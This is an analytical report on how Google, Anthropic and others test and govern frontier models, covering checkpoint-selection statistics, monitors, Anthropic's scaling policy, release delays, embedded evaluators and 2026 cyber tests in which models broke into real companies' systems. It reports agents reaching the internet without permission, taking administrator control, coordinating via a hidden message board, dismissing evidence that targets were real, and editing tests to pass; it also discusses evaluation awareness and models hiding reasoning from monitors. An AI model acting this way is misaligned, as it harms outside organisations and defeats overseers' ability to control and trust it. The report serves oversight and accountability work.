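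Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and evading human oversight. Google relied partly on what it called holistic assessments, in which experts weigh many results together. thezvi argued that this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely if the people in charge only want to look safe. He still considered the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far.

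### A lucky checkpoint: an invented example

Repeated testing can produce a misleading score even if nobody leaks the test questions or trains on them. In a hypothetical example, a development team has ten checkpoints, and each truly breaks a safety rule on 5% of prompts. The team tests each checkpoint on 400 prompts and chooses the one with the lowest measured violation rate.

On average, a checkpoint will break the rule on 20 of the 400 prompts, but chance will move the result up or down. The usual size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is:

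√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

Now assume that the ten errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. The lowest of ten such results is, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the true value. A rough check shows why. Any one result has a 6.7% chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too low. The chance that all ten avoid this is 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 50%, so half the time at least one checkpoint will look that good. The expected score of the best-looking checkpoint is therefore:

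5% − (1.54 × 1.1%) ≈ 3.3%.

The chosen checkpoint seems to break the rule a third less often than it really does, and it is no safer than the other nine.

Suppose the developer will release only a model that scores 4% or less, and none of the checkpoints should pass. If the team picks one at random and tests it once, it will pass about one time in five. If the team tests all ten and picks the one with the lowest score, that one will pass about nine times in ten. When an outside group tests the chosen checkpoint on 400 new prompts, the earlier luck does not carry over, so the expected score returns to 5% and the chance of passing to one in five.

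Independence is a strong assumption. It would be reasonable if each checkpoint got its own random sample of prompts, but teams often reuse the same prompts, and checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same ones. Their errors are then correlated, which makes it harder for one checkpoint to stand out by luck. If the correlation were 0.75, the gap would halve and the best checkpoint would show about 4.2%. But reusing prompts creates another problem. If those 400 happen to be easy, all ten checkpoints will look too safe. New prompts help with this as well.

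Keeping the prompts secret doesn't stop developers from sending checkpoints to the outside group until one passes by luck. The group should therefore report how many versions it tested and use a larger test for the final one. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error falls by half, and a checkpoint with a true rate of 5% would get under the 4% limit less than one time in twenty.

### What the developers lose

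Developers who get only a summary may not know what to fix. Suppose they learn that the new model gives unsafe medical advice more often than the old one. The fault might occur only in long conversations, only in Hindi, or only when the user sends a photograph. If they guess wrong, they may retrain the model to refuse harmless medical questions without fixing the fault.

Google reduces this problem in several ways. The developers have their own tests, so they can search for the fault themselves. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that designing a test usually takes several rounds of discussion with the development team and subject experts. The developers can therefore learn what a test measures without seeing the final prompts. For Gemini 2.5, the testers also gave their findings to the teams that put the model into products, and those teams used the findings to decide on further protections,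 such as safety filters. A filter can block dangerous answers before anyone knows why the model gives them, but the fault remains in the model and may reappear in a product without that filter.

Weidinger and colleagues did not report how often a summary was too vague to act on, so it is hard to say how well these methods work. The testers could improve on them by writing a few dozen new examples of each fault for the developers and keeping the original prompts secret. They could also hand over part of the secret set after each release and replace it, but changing the test would make it harder to compare one generation of models with the next, a difficulty Google acknowledged in its Gemini 2.5 report.

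Argon's monitors check the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of bad behaviour. In a passage that thezvi quoted, Google said it used the monitors' signals to find weak points in its systems, but added, "we avoid training directly against our monitors". A model trained against a monitor might learn to hide its reasoning and carry on misbehaving. Google gave up some useful training data to keep the monitors reliable, much as it withholds assurance prompts from its developers.

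### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025, without a model card. *Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of the dispute that followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

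Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing, in apparent breach of Google's promises to the US government and at international meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, Google had committed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson repeated a statement first given to Fortune a week earlier, which said that the company had carried out both development and assurance evaluations before the release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". According to PauseAI, Google did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had taken part.

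If Google's account is accurate, the separate testing group tested the model as it was supposed to and had results before the launch. But nobody outside the company could confirm this or learn what the tests had found while the public was already using the model. The "experimental" label was a weak excuse, because a model's risks depend on what it can do and who can use it, and anyone could use this one.

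Google published a six-page model card later in April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston was concerned that this might leave out versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said the full report would come only after the 2.5 series was generally available. Google published the report that summer.

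A company can reasonably argue for publishing one long report per model family, because closely related models share much of their training and many of their test results, and writing the same explanation for each model leaves staff less time for testing. It can do this and still publish each version's results before people use it. Google has since continued to publish cards for individual models, such as the one listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a specialised version from October 2025.

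Google has also begun publishing safety information sooner for its main models. It released its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro with the model's launch in November 2025. It announced Argon on 30 September 2026, starting with governments and trusted partners in its Fairwind Program, and published the model card on 13 October. On the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described how the company approached the model's safety and security. A short delay is easier to defend when only selected partners have access, although those partners also need the safety information.

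The Launch Review forum could make timely publication a condition of approval. The testers should have their results by the time the forum meets, so Google would only need to finish a short card before opening the model to the public. It could still leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal secret test prompts, and publish the longer report later. The requirement should still apply to a release labeled "experimental" if anyone can sign up to use the model.

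## Anthropic's named officer, repeated testing and delayed releases

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who helps put its safety policy into effect. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Anthropic also publishes long reports on the risks of its models, and in November 2026 it announced that it had postponed releases and training to improve its protections. But its own staff write the reports, set the standards and decide when a delay can end, so the value of these measures depends a good deal on how much outsiders can check.

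### The officer, the board and the reviewers

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to keeping the officer's post and letting staff report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role under an earlier version. The site also reports that Anthropic admitted finishing some evaluations three days late in the policy's first year.

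Naming an officer helps testers who think the company has skipped a step, because they know whom to tell. But if Kaplan is still both that officer and chief science officer, the arrangement fits poorly with the EU Code, which bars the executive who monitors risk from running the activities that create it. A chief science officer presumably has a large say in research. The advantage of having him in the role is that he understands the models better than most compliance managers would. The anonymous channel is weakest when a complaint concerns one of the officer's own decisions.

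Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has announced and defended the company's main delays in his own name. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, also have a formal role in some decisions involving Risk Reports. In these reports, Anthropic sets out the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, explains that the board and the Trust must approve a report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on a "marginal" risk assessment, which estimates how much risk Anthropic adds to what other developers are already causing.

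Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, required an independent outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar, and Anthropic itself decided whether it had redacted enough to need a reviewer. Anthropic partly corrected this on 29 April with version 3.2, which lets the Trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust must also receive regular briefings.

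Outside reviewers can see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The internal draft is especially useful because it lets an outsider check whether the company's reviewers raised a problem that the final report plays down. But a reviewer who starts from a finished report may be too late to affect the releases it covers.

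### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic promised in early versions of the policy not to release a model it found too risky until it had adequate protections. Version 3.0 weakened this promise. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to GovAI, one benefit of the new reports is that Anthropic can say publicly that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

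The argument for the change is that a careful developer who stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can move the industry towards better practice, and that it has more influence when it leads. But every developer can reason the same way. If five companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can describe its own share as small, even though together they add about five points. Assessing the marginal risk is still useful, but a small marginal risk is a poor reason to release a model when the total is already too high.

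Anthropic has changed its promises before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* examined the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, the first Anthropic model to need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. In 2023 the company had committed to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to those thresholds, and that these were missing.

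By 8 July 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4, and the August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, since a threshold written before anyone has seen a capability is partly guesswork. But the safety team cannot hold a capability team to a limit that may change when a model approaches it. Google had the same difficulty when it revised its framework before Gemini 3 Pro. One remedy would be to judge the next model against both the old and new thresholds and publish both results.

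### How test results become an argument for release

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is close to a safety case. It deals mainly with Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, and another that it calls Model 2. On the danger that a model might pursue aims of its own, Anthropic makes a series of claims and supports each one. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that testers have missed, and very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault affecting their behaviour everywhere.

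Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking such a hidden fault very unlikely:

- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such faults are unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes that were adversarial by design suggests that they are somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received was somewhat unlikely to produce one.
- Its alignment assessment makes one unlikely.

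Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI start with the finished model. The argument about training partly addresses this objection. The safety team can hardly make that argument without a full account of the training from the people who did it.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four reasons could support alone, which is justified only if the reasons are fairly independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has a hidden fault, and the evidence behind each reason is four times as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is faulty. If all four reasons are independent, the suspicion falls to about 0.1%. But three of them (earlier models, adversarial training and the assessment) rely on testers being able to recognise a fault. If those three share a single weakness and so count as one piece of evidence, the suspicion falls only to about 1.5%.

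One limitation Anthropic lists is that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". If so, models that recognised the tests could have misled the alignment assessment, both this time and in earlier generations. Another is that abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with smaller models less informative.

Anthropic therefore uses other safeguards alongside its tests. Automated monitors examine how its staff use the models and what the models do during training and evaluation. Sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes and blocking classifiers are meant to stop some harmful actions before they take effect. Anthropic also conducts a review before internal deployment. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may be good at finding gaps in a long document, but it should not count as an independent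 reviewer of a report on its own family of models.

### Repeated testing and what the training team does with it

Automated behaviour tests make it practical to test many checkpoints, because a safety team can run the same test on each new checkpoint overnight. In a typical test, one model plays a user and invents a situation, such as a manager asking for a false sales figure. The model under test responds over several turns, using tools if it needs them, and a third model grades the transcript for lying, flattery or exceeding permissions. People then read the worst transcripts, partly because the grader makes mistakes.

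The number of conversations matters because the worst behaviour is often rare. If a checkpoint does something dangerous in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 500 independent conversations will miss it about 61% of the time, and a test of 3,000 will miss it about 5% of the time. Human testers could not hold 3,000 long conversations with every checkpoint, but they are better at thinking of situations the automated test doesn't cover.

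The training team can respond to a finding by changing the examples, the rewards or the tasks. If a model learned to edit a failing software test instead of fixing the program, the team could change the task so that editing the test earns no reward. It should then check the next checkpoint with new situations as well as the old ones, because the model may have learned to pass only the old ones. Google keeps its prompts secret for the same reason.

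Some of Anthropic's checks come even earlier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company is improving its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to make models better aligned. It also assesses major algorithmic advances for safety and "monitorability" (how well people and monitors can follow what a model is doing) before using them in training. This is probably the best time to object, because a research team may accept a refusal after a few weeks of work on a new method, but a company will find the method much harder to give up after spending months training a model with it.

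Anthropic has also automated some of its attacks on safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal to build a system that could find ways past its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Hundreds of outside attackers are a good basis for comparison, although Anthropic assessed the results itself. Such a system also lets the safety team attack each new version of a classifier without waiting for another bounty.

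### The model Anthropic held back for four months

Mythos is the clearest case of a safety concern changing a release. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held the model back for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February, but its protections against hacking were not ready, so the company gave access only to a few partners. They used the model to test and strengthen their cyber defences, and Anthropic opened it to the public in June, when the protections were in place.

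This resembles the limited release in the invented example of checkpoints A and B. Limited release suits hacking risks well because trusted partners can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. It also lets the safety team learn from real use while it builds the safeguards.

Amodei published this account in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions as evidence that it mainly wanted to win the race to superintelligence. According to 凤凰网, the list included enormous purchases of computing power, Anthropic's growing use of Claude in its own research, and quiet changes to its safety commitments. Calvin was also angry about a draft federal law that would override stricter state laws and make it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. He believed Anthropic had promoted the draft. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had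 cost the company money or delayed it.

Both men could be right, because a company can delay one product for good reasons and still be racing. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through the delay. That is a real sacrifice, but it also means Anthropic was ahead when it held the model back. The Mythos delay is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival were level or ahead, which is the situation for which version 3.0 relaxed the promise to pause.

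### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law for the most advanced AI and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Several were delays, and news reports confused two of them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said that the company had postponed a public release by six weeks. But the essay applies the six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported.

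The pause on releases is separate from the training delay. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He set no fixed length for that pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both distinguish between the pause and the delay.

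| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fell short of the standard for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its controls | Staff had limited use in the meantime |
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protection of model weights and quality of alignment; smaller research continues |
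| Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Safety and security work is exempt |

The pause on releases is the most relevant to how teams divide work, because a test of the safeguards changed the launch date. A classifier that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for this year's, even if it performs just as well. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 100, and a new model makes each missed request four times as likely to end in a successful attack. The classifier would have to miss only one in 400 to keep the risk the same. In October Anthropic had announced a better way of attacking its biological classifiers, but a better attack can expose weaknesses that take months to repair.

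Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei, who had written only of "pushing back some model launches", but it does mean that customers cannot easily tell which models Anthropic held back or for how long.

### Moving staff from capability work to safety work

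Amodei said the delay to pretraining was meant to hold Anthropic to a higher standard and was not a response to any specific incident, though it followed a summer in which misconfigured cyber tests had let Claude models reach real systems. Anthropic may already have been closer to one of its own limits than his explanation suggests. On 19 November, Techkoll's AI-written summary *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

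Anthropic is using the time to move staff. According to Mathur, it had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

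The transfers could help the safety team more than the six weeks do, because the new staff know how earlier models were trained. The safety team normally has to request that information from colleagues who are busy with the next model. But some of the new staff may end up reviewing their own earlier work, or may expect to return to their old teams in a few months. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by having them build safeguards and explain past training, while longer-serving safety staff judge the models the newcomers helped to make.

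Critics disagree about how much the delays achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay to pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues during those six weeks. Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are compatible, since Lifland addresses when dangerous AI will arrive and Amodei addresses the delay's effect on competition. Neither shows how much safer the next model will be, which depends on what the transferred staff get done.

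### The 14-day wait

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Business Today reported that safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project expects this rule to cause more delay than the pause in pretraining. The group estimates that if Anthropic followed the rule throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait that Amodei proposes would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These medians come from very uncertain forecasts,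 but it makes sense that the rule would cause more delay than the pause, because the wait applies again with each new model.

The rule has another advantage that the forecasts do not measure. Normally the capability team gets the new model first and gains most from using it quickly. The wait gives the safety team up to two weeks to use the model to find security holes, or to examine its behaviour, before the capability team can use it to build a successor. If the safety team finds something alarming, nobody will yet have used the model to build part of the next one.

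Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between capability work and safety work for itself. That line is often unclear. For example, a better reinforcement learning task may both stop a model from cheating and make it a better programmer. If staff design such a task with the new model on day 5, they could reasonably call it alignment work. The safest rule would be to treat any project likely to raise the next model's scores as capability work, and to require a written exception from someone outside the team that wants to do it. This would delay some useful safety research, but only by two weeks.

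### Evaluators with access to the company

Amodei (2026) made his main promise about outside scrutiny in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, committing Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Ball (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei conceded that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and would be free to publish within limits on confidential and security-sensitive material. OpenAI later made a similar commitment.

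Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Many details were unsettled, and Anthropic stressed that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

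The first team with employee-like access came from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this on 15 October and also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator. Johnson later wrote that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had employee-like access, but this was wrong. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which draws on Reuters, describes three tiers:

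- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. The evaluators may challenge these in public.
- METR is in the highest tier. It has employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

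Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require some narrowly defined kinds of redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. Anthropic said that its partnerships with other evaluators were at an early stage, with more limited access.

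Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. Only the architecture is likely to matter much for safety testing. Anthropic reasonably worries that evaluators who also work for its rivals might leak it, and Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share it when the need is serious enough. But changing the architecture can make a model's reasoning harder to follow, so METR may have trouble checking one of Anthropic's most promising safeguards, which is assessing new training methods before using them.

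### Whether Anthropic still judges itself

The terms of access came out of a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open later in the talks. Experts also worry that the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR probably meets this condition more easily than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses use AI.

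Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* were divided. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would receive as many documents as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell answered that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them. He is right that six people cannot check everything, but they can still do useful work if they choose a few important claims and trace the evidence for each to the original test results.

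thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports embedded evaluators but argues that companies have not given them the full access they promised. He also doubts that tests and audits will have "teeth". This is the more serious problem. METR can publish an alarming result, but its right to publish does not let it stop a release. Anthropic's board or the Trust could make METR's findings count for more by requiring a written answer to each serious objection before the company goes ahead.

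METR's access to Anthropic has already produced some information that the company's customers and rivals could not have worked out themselves. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance. Because this finding supports Amodei's case for slowing down, it does not show how the company would react to a finding that threatened a launch.

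In the sharpest criticism of the November delays, the blog Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm them. Anthropic chose both the original and the new date for pretraining, and it will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough. The blog also points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had postponed pretraining by "more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that this disclosure makes the delay likely to be real, since a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. The disclosure does not show that the standard for ending the delay is demanding.

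METR's team could answer much of this criticism. With access to internal systems, it should be able to confirm when Anthropic planned to begin pretraining and when it actually began. It could also search the logs for capability research that used a new model during its first 14 days. For the classifiers, Anthropic would need to write down a pass mark and give it to METR before the next round of tests. METR could later report whether the released version met that mark and whether Anthropic had lowered it in the meantime. The exact attacks could stay secret.

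## Cyber tests that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Developers run such tests with some safeguards switched off, so the sandbox is the main protection for everyone outside it. One group decides what the model should attempt and another keeps it off the internet, and each can easily assume that the other has checked the test setup.

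### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its test in its own research environment, without a contractor. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, the company was using ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Starting on 8 July, agents (copies of a model that use tools to work through a task) got onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were trying to complete the test's tasks, some of which had no proper solution.

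OpenAI had three warnings before agents reached the internet again on 8 July. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was probing the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the shared service, responders found that the agents had also taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

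The last of these responses was quick, but it dealt with the damaged software, not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Staff elsewhere in the company had seen the board in May and again in June.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. On 16 July, it disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's network started the investigation that connected the two events. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

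The missed warnings may also have affected the model. OpenAI said it had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. It later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together, so the open message board may not have caused it. But one team noticed a fault during training in May that was directly relevant to the people who tested the model in July, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers heard about it.

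Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three warnings came before that week. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings. OpenAI's account of the warnings is probably accurate, because it reflects badly on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from that account that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. But OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, which is the decision an outside reviewer would most want to examine.

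### Anthropic's three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox because the test environment was connected to it by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the environment was supplied by Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several large developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the contradiction to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said that neither company had known about it.

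In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows in a real company's database. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day and identified the three incidents among 141,006 runs the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident then known dated from April. The Office of Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic, objecting that nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, although Anthropic reviewed its records without being asked,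 and the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff discovered it in August, before METR's inquiry began, when they were gathering transcripts for METR and found a set of runs that the July search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

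Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September it concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

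The September revision extends responsibility beyond the people who configured and checked the network setting. According to that account, the capability team had trained a reckless model, and the safety team's tests before release had not revealed how reckless it was.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. In a statement carried by CNN and quoted in Willison (2026), a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models, Muse Spark 1.1, internet access during a test. The model then exploited a weakness in another organisation's systems. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* reports that Meta was still investigating and that The Information, a technology news site, had published a report based on unnamed sources earlier that day.

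In its statement, Meta attributes the technical mistake to the contractor but leaves its own part unclear. In a letter to the company that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta contained the model, detected anomalies and authorised the reduced safeguards. The question about authorisation matters most for dividing the work because, although a contractor can make a mistake with the network, only Meta could have decided to hand over a model with weaker protections.

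In a test in May, Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google learned of the incident from Irregular at the end of July but did not announce it, and confirmed it on 18 September after a report in the Wall Street Journal. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt it did not have to disclose the incident because the model had done no damage. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that in all three cases "the model stopped". Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google worked with the testing partner to change its procedures and made sure the three companies knew of the incident. Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

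ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives Google's other reason for staying silent: its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a weak argument, because the model stopped only after it had entered real systems. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that one good outcome proves little. Its internal research model had stopped by itself too, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, and Anthropic concluded that the original result may have been luck. Google would need similar reruns before it could treat Gemini's restraint as a safeguard. Its silence also kept other developers from learning that the same environment had affected a fourth company.

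The delays varied a great deal:

| Incident | Whose environment | Who alerted the developer | Time before the developer knew | Time from then to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI's | Its own monitoring, after Hugging Face had gone public | 12 days from the July internet access | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three | Irregular's | Its own review | Up to about 3 months | 6 days |
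| Anthropic, fourth | Irregular's | Its own staff, preparing for METR | About 7 months | Some weeks at most |
| Meta | Irregular's | Probably Irregular, in late July | Unclear | Probably 1 to 2 weeks |
| Google | Irregular's | Irregular | At least 2 months | About 7 weeks, after a press report |

### The contractor's account

Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The Irish Times linked the company to it, but according to OpenAI's report, that test ran in OpenAI's own research environment. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described its incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate. OpenAI also had an incident in an Irregular test, so the contractor's mistake affected all four developers.

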